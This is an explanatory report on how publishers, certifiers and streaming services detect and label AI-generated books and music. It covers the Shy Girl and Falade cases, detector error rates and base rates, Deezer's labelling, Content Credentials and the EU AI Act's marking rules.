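| | Honest books approved | False claims approved | False share of labels |
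|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Drafts are hard to fake | 810 | 10 | 1% |
| Drafts are easy to fake | 810 | 80 | 9% |

In the last row, inspection denies the label to 90 honest authors and lowers the share of false labels by only one percentage point. These numbers are invented, and the real figures probably fall between those in the last two rows. Test submissions with faked drafts would show where Books by People falls in that range, but a publisher would have to agree to send them in.

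Evidence that involves other people is harder to fake than drafts. A model can generate a fake email from an editor, but the inspector can ring the editor to check. A scheme that works through publishers has an advantage here over an authors' union, since the publisher's staff have dealt with the author for months. But editors often first see a novel after the author has finished a full draft, so they can describe only how she revised it, not how she wrote it.

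## Two novels withdrawn over suspected AI use

In 2026 two novelists lost American book deals because people suspected that AI had written some of their work. In the first case, detection software had classified most of the text as AI-generated. In the second, the author's agents said they could no longer vouch for how he had written the book.

### *Shy Girl*

In February 2025, Mia Ballard self-published *Shy Girl*, a horror novel about a woman whose captor makes her live as his pet. Readers soon complained online that it read like AI. Hachette bought it anyway, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026. In January 2026, a YouTube critic went through the prose's faults in a video lasting two hours and 40 minutes, which more than a million people watched.

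In *I Had the Literary Scoop of the Year*, McIlroy (2026), a publishing consultant, describes hearing about the complaints from an employee of Pangram, the detector company. He got the British ebook through a friend in Austria, removed the bonus material and sent the text to Pangram, which reported that 78.4% of it was AI-generated. Two other detectors, Originality and GPTZero, supported that result. McIlroy took the story to *The New York Times*, which ran its own check with several detectors and found "gaps in logic" and too many melodramatic adjectives, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

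Hachette canceled the American edition in March and stopped selling the British one, which had sold 1,800 print copies (The Washington Times, 2026). Somers (2026), in *Hachette Cancels ‘Shy Girl’ For Being AI Generated*, quotes the publisher as saying that it decided before the *Times* article appeared. The reporter contacted Hachette before publishing, so that could be true even if the newspaper's questions prompted the decision.

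Ballard denies using AI. She told the *Times* that an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version had used it, and that she was taking legal action. countercraft reports in *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* that she had earlier written in a YouTube comment that a friend had "changed a lot of the wording" and that she had no time for a final check.

Ballard and her critics agree that somebody used AI on the book but disagree about who did. A detector can't settle this, because it would give the same score whoever had added the words. Nobody has established how much of the text is affected either. If Pangram's figure and Ballard's account are both right, the editor replaced most of the novel. Hachette says it reviewed the text at length, but how it reached its conclusion remains unclear.

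Under the Authors Guild's definition it would hardly matter who used the AI, but for Ballard's reputation it matters a great deal.

Hachette's editors also had a chance to notice any signs of AI use. McIlroy compared the self-published and British editions and found copy edits throughout, so someone at the publisher had read the text closely.

### *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*

Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas, wrote a crime novel that 14 publishers bid for. Minotaur, an imprint of Macmillan, won it in a two-book deal. Warner's *Book Publishing Doesn't Know What It Thinks About AI* puts the deal at $2.4 million, and other reports range from $2 million to $4 million.

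On 29 July his agents withdrew the book. In an email printed in The InSneider's *AI Scandal Rocks Publishing World*, they said Falade had assured them he had not used AI "as a resource in the writing or editorial process", but they could "no longer substantiate that". One of the agents, Marc Gerald, said Falade gave conflicting answers after an editor raised concerns during the submission process, according to KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026).

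Falade says he is innocent and that nobody asked him about AI. He says the story, characters and voice are his own, and that his drafts, notes and WhatsApp messages support this. He admits using AI for research. SmarterArticles reports that he ran a model on his own computer and asked it, among other things, about the chemistry of disposing of a body.

That admission might explain the conflicting answers, because an author could truthfully say he had not used AI for writing and later mention using it for research. But the agents have not said publicly what changed in his account.

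Much less is established here than in Ballard's case. The agents never said that AI wrote the book, and Gerald says his agency did not run a detector on it. Some trade publications ran the manuscript through Pangram, and Falade says a journalist did something similar without his consent, producing a report with a count of 46 em dashes and 18 sentences of the form "not X, but Y". If the novel has 90,000 words, that is about one dash every 2,000 words, and many human novelists use more.

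Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026) finds it telling that the agents gave up a commission of at least $300,000. Their decision does suggest serious doubts. But an agency sells to the same editors year after year, so it might drop a book that was probably written honestly if the remaining risk threatened its reputation. No independent reviewer has published a finding on Falade's drafts and messages, the evidence most likely to help him.

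### How a detector works

A company trains a detector on many texts, knowing which were written by people and which by AI. The software learns which features are more common in each group, then looks for them in new text.

SmarterArticles describes an experiment with very simple classifiers that looked only at single words. Researchers cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. The model often changed "said" to "remarked" and "cried" to "exclaimed". The classifiers told the originals from the rewrites with 93 to 98% accuracy, while 119 people who took the same kind of test scored 49.9%, about the same as chance.

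Suppose a simple classifier adds two points to a passage's score for each "remarked" or "exclaimed" and subtracts one for each "said" or "cried". A passage with two uses of "remarked" and one of "said" scores 3. If the software labels anything above 2 as AI, it flags this passage. Raising the cutoff to 4 would flag fewer human writers but miss more AI text. At any cutoff, a novelist who often uses "remarked" is more likely to be flagged than one who prefers "said".

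The classifier's 98% score in the experiment overstates its ability to detect AI writing. The human excerpts came from two authors writing about a century ago, and all the rewrites came from one model, so the classifier could score well partly by telling century-old English from modern English.

Commercial detectors use more data and subtler features, and they usually report what proportion of a text appears to be AI-generated. Pangram's 78% for *Shy Girl* means that 78% of the text appeared to be AI-generated, but it is easily misread as a 78% chance that AI wrote the book.

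A high proportion of flagged text across a whole novel is stronger evidence than one flagged page, because occasional random errors would affect only a few passages. But errors may not be random, since something about an author's style could trigger the detector throughout the book.

### How often detectors are wrong

Pangram says it wrongly flags only 0.01% of human creative writing, according to 凤凰网. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, notes that Pangram tends to do very well in independent evaluations. The general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon is also very accurate on fully AI-written documents. Detectors are therefore much more accurate than their reputation suggests when nobody has tried to disguise the text.

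A false-positive rate as low as 0.01% is very hard to confirm. A tester would need to run the detector on about 30,000 human texts without a single false positive to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. The texts would also have to be new to the detector, because its training data may include famous old novels. Unpublished manuscripts that an editor received before 2020 would make a good test.

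False positives happen. Filters at Ingram, a large book distributor, wrongly identified a book as AI-generated, according to a Publishers Weekly item quoted by ArtsJournal. Mary Rasenberger of the Authors Guild has heard of several writers whose own work was flagged, and Falade says the same happened to manuscripts of his from as far back as 2017. But Warner, who publishes books at She Writes Press, has run her own writing through Pangram about seven times without a false positive. That is weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flagged a third of human work would still clear seven samples in a row about 6% of the time.

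An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for some writers. Suppose a tenth of authors write in a second language. If a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of their books and 0.5% of everyone else's, its overall error rate is 1%, but more than half of the authors it wrongly flags are second-language writers. A certifier should ask for separate figures for these writers before relying on a detector. Human readers can also have trouble telling AI text from second-language writing. The InSneider reported hearing that some people who read Falade's manuscript suspected AI early on, but that publishers may have attributed the oddities to a language barrier.

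Edited text is harder to classify. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute gave Pangram a short ChatGPT answer, which it rated 100% AI-generated, though with low confidence. After she edited the answer by hand, Pangram rated it 100% "moderately AI assisted". A sample of her own writing passed. Three short samples can't establish an error rate, but they illustrate a problem for labels. A certifier has to say yes or no to a book, and "moderately AI assisted" doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft.

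Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of Indicator, a publication about digital deception, tested Pangram on 588 AI-written samples he had chosen, and it classed 86% of them as human. He was trying to make it fail, so the figure is a poor guide to how many ordinary machine-written novels would get through. But it shows that somebody determined to fool the detector can often succeed. Mantzarlis still considers Pangram "probably a pretty solid tool" for large collections, but he is "extremely worried" about people using it to judge individual cases.

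### How many flagged authors are innocent?

Even a fairly accurate detector can wrongly flag many books if most of the books it checks are human-written. Suppose 500 of 10,000 books, or 5%, are AI-written. A detector that catches 90% of them flags 450. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,500 human-written books, that adds 95. Of the 545 flagged books, 95, or about 17%, are human-written.

It is tempting to think that a flagged author must be 99% likely to be guilty, because the detector is wrong about only 1% of human books. But that 1% applies to a much larger group. The share of innocent people among those flagged is

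*f* × (1 − *q*) / [*f* × (1 − *q*) + *d* × *q*]

where *q* is the share of books that are AI-written, *f* is the false-positive rate and *d* is the chance of catching an AI-written book. With Pangram's own figure of 0.01% for *f*, the detector would wrongly flag about one book instead of 95, and only 0.2% of the flagged authors would be innocent.

The answer also depends heavily on how common AI writing is:

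| AI-written share of 10,000 books | AI-written books flagged | Innocent share of those flagged, if *f* is 1% | Innocent share of those flagged, if *f* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 52% | 1% |
| 5% | 450 | 17% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 2,250 | 3% | 0.03% |

The top row may be the most realistic for a voluntary label, because authors who used AI can choose not to apply. A detector with a 1% error rate would then be wrong about half of the people it flagged.

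*Shy Girl* differed because readers had complained about it for months before McIlroy sent it to Pangram, so it was already more likely to contain AI text than a book picked at random. The complaints make the detector's result more convincing, though not as much as fully independent evidence would, because readers and detectors may react to the same habits of style.

The same caution applies to McIlroy's advice that publishers use at least three detectors. If each wrongly flagged 1% of human books, and their errors were unrelated, all three would wrongly flag the same book only once in a million. If they all tended to misjudge the same unusual writers, the combined rate could stay close to 1%. McIlroy warns that all three could be wrong, and that their reports are a reason to talk to the author, not proof of guilt.

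### A seal based on a score

Verify My Writing nevertheless bases its seal on a detector, requiring a Pangram score of at least 95 out of 100. Friedman describes the score as reflecting both the likelihood and the amount of human writing, so a score of 94 could mean a slight likelihood of AI writing throughout the book or a high likelihood in one chapter.

If the score measured only the amount, a 90,000-word novel could contain 4,500 machine-written words and still get the seal. The novel in the earlier example, whose editor secretly used a chatbot, would pass with 2,250. A book written entirely by a human might fail. Andrea Bartz, a bestselling novelist, told WIRED that she wrote parts of *Delete Your Account*, due in 2027, in imitation of a chatbot. She worries that a detector will classify her parody as machine-written.

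ProudlyHuman, an Australian certifier founded by Alan Finkel, the country's former chief scientist, and Trevor Woods, a former university executive, adds other checks to the detector score. An applicant verifies an email address and a phone number, pays, and declares that she used no more than a minimal amount of generative AI. For text, the company combines several detectors into a probability that the work is AI-generated. It refuses to certify work that scores above a certain threshold, and a person reviews unclear cases. Authors can appeal. The company also checks that the published book is the one it tested, so that an author can't submit one text and sell another.

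These safeguards mostly protect honest authors. A cheat can buy access to a detector and keep revising until her book passes. Suppose all 10,000 books in the example apply for a seal. The detector approves 9,405 human books and 50 AI-written ones, so only 0.5% of the seals are false. But if 86% of the AI-written books got through, as Mantzarlis's samples did, 430 seals would be false, or 4.4%. Without any test, 5% of the seals would be false. A detector-based seal can therefore keep out careless cheats, but it offers readers little protection from those who test and revise their books before applying.

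### Screening and counting

A certifier could instead use the detector to decide whose drafts to inspect. Of the 545 books that the detector flagged among the 10,000, 450 would be AI-written, compared with about 27 of 545 books chosen at random. At $250 for a short inspection, inspecting either group would cost about $136,000.

However, scanning all 10,000 books at Verify My Writing's top price of $90 a book would cost $900,000, so screening makes sense only if the certifier can get a far lower price. The certifier would also need to inspect some unflagged books at random, because otherwise a cheat who passed the scan would face no further check.

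A screen gives innocent authors a chance to show their drafts before anyone decides against them. But if one honest author in ten keeps no usable records, nine or ten of the 95 innocent authors could not clear themselves.

Detectors are best suited to counting, because a known error rate can be corrected for. In the example, the detector flags 5.45% of all books. Subtract the 1% it would flag if every book were human, then divide by 0.89, the difference between its 90% and 1% rates:

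(5.45% − 1%) / 0.89 = 5%

This gives the true share without identifying which authors used AI. The correction fails if the error rates are wrong for these books, for instance because many authors have disguised their AI text.

Research on the whole market can still lead to an accusation against one author. The computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of thousands of self-published Amazon novels suggested that *Daggermouth*, a dystopian romance by H.M. Wolfe, might be 60% AI-generated, according to Self-Publishing Advice. Jane Friedman pointed out that the research was mainly about how AI may be diluting the market, but *The Atlantic* ran an article about the book the day before the hardcover came out. Wolfe denied using AI, and her publisher, Simon & Schuster, stood by her.

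### Who has to prove what

The penalties in the three cases did not match the strength of the published evidence. Ballard lost her American edition with a detector score of 78%, Wolfe kept her publisher with a score of 60%, and Falade lost his deal although his agents had not run a detector. Timing may have mattered more. Warner notes that a publisher can hardly stop a book once copies are in the warehouse, whereas Falade's novel was not due until 2028.

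Publishers have a reason to demand proof even from authors who are probably honest. American copyright protects AI-generated material only where a person has contributed enough of the expression, and prompts alone are not enough. A company paying millions for exclusive rights wants to be sure it will get them. A publisher can reasonably turn down a risky investment on weaker evidence than it would need to accuse an author of lying.

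Outsiders rarely notice the difference between being unable to confirm that a person wrote a book and finding that AI did. Falade's agents wrote only that they could not authenticate the manuscript, and within days newspapers had named him in stories about AI use. ProudlyHuman uses similarly careful language when a work fails. "We say that we could not confirm that it was human-written", Finkel told the Reuters Institute. Falade's experience suggests that keeping the refusal private protects an author much more than careful wording does.

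Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes the industry researcher Rachel Noorda asking how authors who haven't used AI will prove the "humanness" of their writing. At present, each author has to persuade whoever is paying. McIlroy wants a presumption of innocence, and regrets that Hachette canceled *Shy Girl* instead of publishing it with a warning and letting readers judge. Publishing it with a warning would have been fairer to Ballard, but readers would have had to rely on the publisher's guess about the text.

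A false accusation of AI use hurts the author most. She may lose her advance and her reputation, while the publisher that drops her loses one book from its list. The detector company loses little unless someone can show that it was wrong, which is seldom possible. Authors can also be harmed without a detector. Bartz told WIRED that she had heard of authors getting large numbers of bad reviews on Goodreads just because their books "read like AI".

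Some groups of authors may also face more suspicion than others. Katsha (2026), in *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations*, reports that Falade said three Black authors had major deals canceled or disrupted in 2026 over suspicions about AI, while popular white writers who admitted using it were "still doing fine". Three cases are too few to establish bias, and Warner points out that Wolfe, also a writer of color, kept her publisher's support. But if people scan one group's books twice as often, even a detector that treats every author alike will produce twice as many false accusations against that group for the same number of honest books.

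Hachette's chief executive, David Shelley, opposes scanning submissions. He said after the *Shy Girl* affair that it would create "a very different sort of atmosphere between authors and publishers", according to The New Publishing Standard. Publishers can instead ask authors whether they used AI. She Writes Press does this on its submission form, but Warner says that people ignore the question or lie. She admits that a publisher is unlikely to accept a book whose author discloses using AI. While that is true, the question mostly penalizes honest authors, and publishers will be tempted to scan the manuscripts of everyone who answers no.

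## Deezer and the labelling of AI music

Deezer, a music-streaming company in Paris, scans new tracks for AI-generated music instead of asking musicians whether they used AI. It began scanning at the start of 2025, and that June it started labelling albums that contain fully AI-generated tracks. The Authors Guild and Books by People label human work, but Deezer labels AI-generated work and leaves the rest unmarked, so a human musician doesn't have to apply, pay a fee or keep her drafts.

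### What happens to a labelled track

Deezer keeps labelled tracks on the service but leaves them out of automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), subscribers will also be able to hide these tracks from search results before the end of 2026. Separately, Deezer looks for fake streams, such as plays by bots, and pays no royalties on them, whoever made the music.

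AI uploads have grown quickly since Deezer (2025) launched the label, as the company's later announcements and Reuters' *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (2026) show:

| Date | Fully AI tracks a day | Share of uploads |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 20,000 | 18% |
| November 2025 | over 50,000 | 34% |
| January 2026 | about 60,000 | 39% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

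Few people listen to fully AI tracks. In October 2026 they drew 1 to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that share still held, real listening to AI tracks would make up 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams.

Deezer's totals don't fit its daily figures well. It flagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, according to Deezer (2026), and more than 42 million by the end of August 2026. The difference averages about 118,000 a day over the first eight months of 2026. Deezer may also have flagged older tracks as its detector improved.

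### Traces of the generator

Services such as Suno and Udio turn a written prompt into a finished song. The last part of most music generators, the decoder, builds the sound wave by stretching a much shorter series of numbers, which leaves faint spikes of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. For example, if a decoder layer stretches 2,000 numbers a second into 16,000, spikes can appear at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 hertz. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the spikes' positions depend on the decoder's design and not on the songs used to train it. A detector can therefore look for the spikes without judging whether the music sounds human.

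For *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, three Deezer researchers (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) passed each of 25,000 real recordings through nine versions of such decoders. Every artificial track had a real counterpart with the same tune and file quality, so their detector couldn't score well just by learning that AI music is more often pop. It was 99.8% accurate.

SoundGuys reports that Deezer gives the same accuracy for its commercial detector. The detector covers Suno, Udio and Riffusion, and Deezer says it can add almost any other generator once it has examples of the output. Deezer's sales page, *Detect AI music*, puts the false-positive rate below 0.01%. If Deezer receives about 90,000 human tracks a day, a rate of 0.01% would mean nine wrong labels a day, or roughly 3,300 a year. Nearly every label would still be right because so many of the uploads are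 AI-generated, unlike the books in a voluntary scheme.

Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed that rate. *ArtifactBench* (Oh, 2026) tested a public research version of the detector, which differs from the commercial one. That version caught 97% of Suno tracks and 88% of Udio tracks, but only 33% of a mixed set from nine generators. It wrongly flagged 2% of real recordings from an open music archive and 21% of real recordings from the web that Oh included because they were hard to classify. The web set began with only 73 tracks, so the 21% is rough. Oh's own detector came first in the test, which is another reason for some caution.

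### Can listeners tell?

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries and asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Deezer (2025), which paid for the survey, announced that 97% had failed. All three tracks were rock. AI had made two, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025).

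Deezer didn't explain in its announcement what counted as failing. If people had to judge all three tracks correctly, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. Only 3% passed, so listeners did much worse than chance. Perhaps many of them took all three clips for human work, or thought the old recording sounded artificial. Someone who judged two of the three correctly would also have failed, so the result doesn't show that 97% of people can't recognize AI music in general.

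The second survey, reported in Wendel (2026), *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, found that 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated tracks. Deezer contrasts this with its own records. Of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services that October, nearly 57% brought at least one such track with them. But these newcomers were not the people surveyed, and a single track was enough to count. If each newcomer brought 500 tracks, an AI share of about one in 600 would produce that 57%. Most people probably have more AI music than they think, but less than the comparison suggests.

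### Why a platform can check cheaply

Deezer already has every file, so it can scan a track without asking the musician for anything. It processes over 150,000 deliveries a day. Scanning them at $90 each, the price Verify My Writing charges for a book, would cost over $13.5 million a day, so Deezer's cost per track must be a tiny fraction of $90.

Deezer checks every track, so its audit rate in the deterrence formula is 100%. It can also reduce the gain from passing off AI work as human, because it controls recommendations and royalties. A book certifier can withdraw its logo, but it can't stop a shop from promoting the book.

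Fraud gives Deezer a weaker reason to check tracks than it may seem, because musicians bear the direct loss. Deezer's chief executive told Reuters that its royalty pool is 70% of subscriber revenue. If the pool is €10 million, shared equally among streams, and 2% of the streams are fake, the fraudsters take €200,000 from real musicians, while Deezer still pays out €10 million. Deezer's own losses are indirect, such as the cost of storing unwanted tracks and the risk that subscribers leave or record companies complain. Deezer does avoid the usual conflict of interest in certification, since uploaders don't pay it for a favorable verdict.

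Deezer protects against fraud mostly by refusing to pay for fake streams, which it could do without knowing who made the music. The label mainly helps listeners who want to avoid AI music.

### Altered and partly AI tracks

Simple changes to the sound can hide a generator's traces. When Afchar and colleagues shifted the pitch by up to two semitones, their detector's accuracy in identifying audio from some decoders fell from over 99% to between 1 and 3%. It still classed 99.4% of the human recordings correctly. The detector apparently classed a track as human if it found none of the traces it had learned to detect.

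New generators cause the same problem. A detector trained on one family of decoders caught almost nothing made with another. Further training fixed particular failures, and Dugelay and colleagues have since designed a detector that withstands changes in speed. But Afchar and colleagues warn that "there will always be an unseen manipulation or generation method", and compare detectors to antivirus software that needs regular updates. They suggest that having AI companies watermark their output might be more efficient, and lawmakers have begun to require this.

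Partly AI tracks are harder to deal with, because Deezer's label is only for fully AI-generated music. Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, took 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals and the accompaniment. They passed one part, both or neither through a decoder to imitate AI music, then mixed the parts again. A standard research detector classed every wholly real and wholly artificial song correctly. With the two parts at equal gain, it also classed these mixed songs as fully AI-generated:

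| Artificial part | Songs classed as fully AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Accompaniment only | 99% |
| Vocals only | 55% |

The detector uses high frequencies, where drums are usually louder than voices. Turning the artificial vocals down by 12 decibels cut the second figure to 12%. If Deezer's commercial detector works similarly, a singer who records her own voice over an AI band will almost certainly get the label, while a producer who adds an AI singer to a real band has a fair chance of avoiding it. The Deezer team is working on detecting AI vocals and AI accompaniment separately.

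A label that correctly identifies AI-generated audio can still seem unfair to a songwriter. In a reply to *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System* (Jaime.Deezer, 2025), an announcement on the company's forum, one user described writing a song and spending hundreds of dollars on singers who performed it badly. The user then had AI perform it, added a human harmony, and was offended when Deezer labelled it as AI-generated. The label describes the recording, but a listener could easily think it also applies to the melody and words.

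### Appeals and the company's interests

Musicians can appeal against a label, but they need evidence similar to the process evidence that publishers ask of authors. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* lists the evidence wanted by this distributor, which delivers independent musicians' recordings to streaming services. The company asks for proof of work on the recording, along with long-running social media accounts, live footage and press coverage. A teenager releasing her first song may have no live footage or press coverage, and an established performer's concert videos can't show whether she used Suno on her latest recording.

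Boisvert (2026) argues in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* that AI detection tools do more harm than good. This would be hard to believe of a detector that wrongly flags one human track in 10,000, but other companies also sell detectors, and Ircam, a French music research institute, promises only that its detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human tracks. At a rate of 1%, a service receiving 90,000 human tracks a day could mislabel 900 of them.

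Deezer depends on some of the companies whose music it checks for AI. It needs the major record companies' catalogues far more than it needs any one unknown musician, and Rigaud and colleagues note that major record companies now have partnerships with AI music services. If the detector flags a star's next single, Deezer will have a strong commercial reason to review the result.

Deezer also benefits from public worry about AI music. It has licensed its detector to others since January 2026, and Music Business Worldwide's *After licensing its AI detection tech to the music industry* notes that Deezer's free playlist scanner appears beside an invitation to move one's library to Deezer. As suggested for book certifiers, an outside laboratory could check the company's claims with test submissions, including altered and mixed tracks.

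### "Human-first" music

Some independent musicians and record labels instead describe their own work as "human-first". In Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026), the music-technology founder Cynthia Zhu welcomes the phrase but calls it worthless as a signal, since anyone can use it. She wants a neutral body to define the phrase and distributors to add a declaration to their upload forms. A musician who lied would then breach her contract and could lose her account. The declaration would have to be detailed, because "AI was involved" covers both a mastering tool and a synthetic lead singer.

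Zhu thinks distributors could do this at almost no extra cost. Jeffrey Anthony replied in Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) that the costs begin when a distributor accuses a customer of lying. The distributor then needs investigators, a public standard and an appeals process, and may end up in court. The customer can take the same song to another distributor. His point about costs also applies to the Authors Guild's scheme.

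Anthony directs the Musical Form Institute, which offers a Certificate of Embodied Production as an alternative. Recordings must contain no generative AI, no pitch correction and no "grid correction", which moves notes to exact machine timing. The institute, which had applied to register the certificate as a US certification mark, would evaluate recordings and could revoke certificates. The certificate is more specific than "human-first", and it comes from outside the platforms and distributors. But it would exclude a singer who used software to fix one flat note, so it suits listeners who want unedited performances better than those who only want to avoid AI.

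Zhu also writes that no detector is worth trusting. The results for unaltered Suno tracks suggest that this is too pessimistic. A distributor could at least use a detector to choose which declarations to investigate.

### What a missing label suggests

Once a platform labels some AI work, people may assume that the rest is human. How far they are right depends on how much the platform catches. Suppose half of all uploads are AI-generated and the platform never labels a human track by mistake. Using the catch rates from Oh's test:

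| Share of AI tracks that get a label | AI share of the unlabelled tracks |
|---|---|
| 97% (as with Suno) | 3% |
| 88% (as with Udio) | 11% |
| 33% (as with the nine other generators) | 40% |
| None | 50% |

Listeners can also miss a label because of where the app displays it. One Deezer user complained in November 2025 that the mobile app showed the label on an album's page but not on the song itself, so someone playing a mixed playlist would not have seen it.

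A missing label means something different on Spotify, which asks creators to label AI-generated songs themselves, according to Fortune (2026). Spotify also labels "AI Personas", AI creators who pose as human artists, and removes their music from recommendations, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). The persona label depends on who the artist is, so a real person who generates every song with AI could go without it.

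Social media platforms fail to label many AI images and videos. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI content with standard machine-readable marks to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only 61% of it got a label. In a separate sample of expert-identified deepfakes, 33% had one.

People can draw conclusions from a label about truth as well as origin. LeeYouk summarizes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which participants judged true and false claims illustrated with human-made or AI-generated images. Labelling the AI images made participants less likely to believe false claims shown with them. But it also made participants more receptive to false claims with human-made images and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI images. They seem to have treated the label as evidence about the claim, though it described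 only the image. The experiment doesn't show how listeners treat unlabelled songs, which usually come with no factual claim.

With human-authorship labels, readers are likely to make the opposite mistake and assume that an unlabelled book is machine-made. If 5% of books are AI-written and another 5% truthfully carry the label, only 5.3% of the unlabelled books are AI-written.

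## Content Credentials and the European duty to mark AI output

Deezer's detector looks for traces that music generators leave by accident. The companies behind the generators could instead mark their output on purpose, and European law now requires them to. They can attach a provenance record, which is data about where a file came from and how it changed, or embed a watermark in the output itself, for example by slightly biasing the choice of words.

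Neither kind of mark certifies human work. But if every AI system marked its output, a reader could conclude that an unmarked novel came from a person, and honest authors wouldn't have to prove that they wrote their own work.

### How a signed record works

The leading standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The public knows these records as Content Credentials. Google's Pixel 10 phone supports them, YouTube tags some videos as "captured with a real camera", and LinkedIn puts a "Cr" symbol on images that carry them, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on a companion standard for creators' identities.

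Making and checking a record takes four steps:

1. A camera or program writes down its statements, such as when it took a picture or whether it used AI to remove an object.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, the short code described earlier, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key.
4. The viewer's software recalculates the hash, checks the signature with a matching public key, and looks up whether an organization on a trust list vouches for that key.

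The toy hash in the section on drafts turned "cat" into 65. Suppose the signer's public rule is to cube the signature, divide by 85 and compare the remainder with the hash. The signature 10 passes, because 10³ is 1,000, which is 11 × 85 with a remainder of 65. Anyone can check this, but the signer used a secret key, 43, to find the 10, by dividing 65⁴³ by 85 and taking the remainder. If somebody changes "cat" to "act", the hash becomes 67 and the signature no longer passes. A forger could break this toy by trying every number up to 84, but real keys are far too large for that.

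The trust list is necessary because anyone can make a pair of keys and claim to be Nikon. heise online's *Photo news* compares the system to the padlock in a web browser, which relies on a certificate that the website's owner must renew and that the issuer can revoke.

Suppose a writing program signs the file of a finished novel with the statement "a person typed this text". If the signature is valid, the holder of the program's key made that statement about this exact file, and nobody has altered the file since. The statement may still be false or misleading. An author who typed out a chatbot's words from another screen would get the same valid signature.

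### Who may sign

C2PA runs a conformance program that checks whether cameras, phones and software follow the standard and protect their signing keys. A product that passes can get a certificate from an authority on the trust list. The program therefore certifies products that sign files and does not examine individual photographs or novels. Books by People similarly started by certifying publishers instead of books.

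A C2PA record can leave the creator anonymous, but the Creator Assertions Working Group has designed a way to add identity statements. A trusted third party confirms, for example, that the creator controls a particular website or social media account, and issues a credential she can attach to her work. Eric Scouten, who co-chairs the group, stresses that it doesn't judge whether the content is true.

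An identity statement could still help support a claim of human authorship. A novelist could link ten books to one pen name without revealing her real name, so a false claim about the eleventh would endanger the reputation of all of them. An identity statement would do little against a seller who uses a new name for each book.

Provenance records are easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include the original image's record, and many websites strip records from uploads. Text loses them even more easily. A PDF can carry a record, but copying a paragraph into an email copies only the characters. A novel also passes through a word processor, a typesetting program and an ebook converter, each of which produces a new file with a new hash. For the record to survive, every program would have to preserve the history and sign the new file. A printed book can at most carry a code that links to a record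 elsewhere.

### A genuine signature on a fake photograph

Nikon added C2PA records to its Z6 III camera in August 2025, mainly for news organizations and creators who need people to trust their pictures. Within about a week, the company confirmed a flaw and suspended the service. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

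The camera used its valid key to sign a picture it had not taken, so software that checked the hash and the signature found nothing wrong.

Nikon revoked all the certificates it had issued for the service. This was the right response, but it meant that honest photographers could no longer use their records as proof, and it didn't fully stop false records. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's online service since the suspension could still sign photos. Checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't by default, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also reports. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could and asked the developers of one tool to change its default.

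The same could happen to authors. If a writing program's maker had to revoke its certificates, every novelist who relied on that program would lose part of her evidence, including for books already on sale. An author who had also emailed drafts to her editor would still have those emails as evidence.

Even with the flaw fixed, a signed picture could still be inauthentic. If someone uses a perfectly secure camera to photograph a good print of an AI-generated picture, the camera will accurately record that it took a photograph.

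### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and must offer a way to detect the marks. They have to do this even if a person made part of the work. The European Commission (2026) explains in its guidelines which uses count:

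| What the AI system does to a text | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Writes new text | Yes |
| Summarizes it | Yes |
| Rewrites it, changing style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrects grammar and spelling | No |
| Translates it | No |

Deployers must label deepfakes with a notice that people can see or hear. Deepfakes are realistic AI-generated images, audio or video that people could mistake for authentic. AI music in the style of an existing artist can count as a deepfake. For creative works, the label may go somewhere unobtrusive, such as the packaging.

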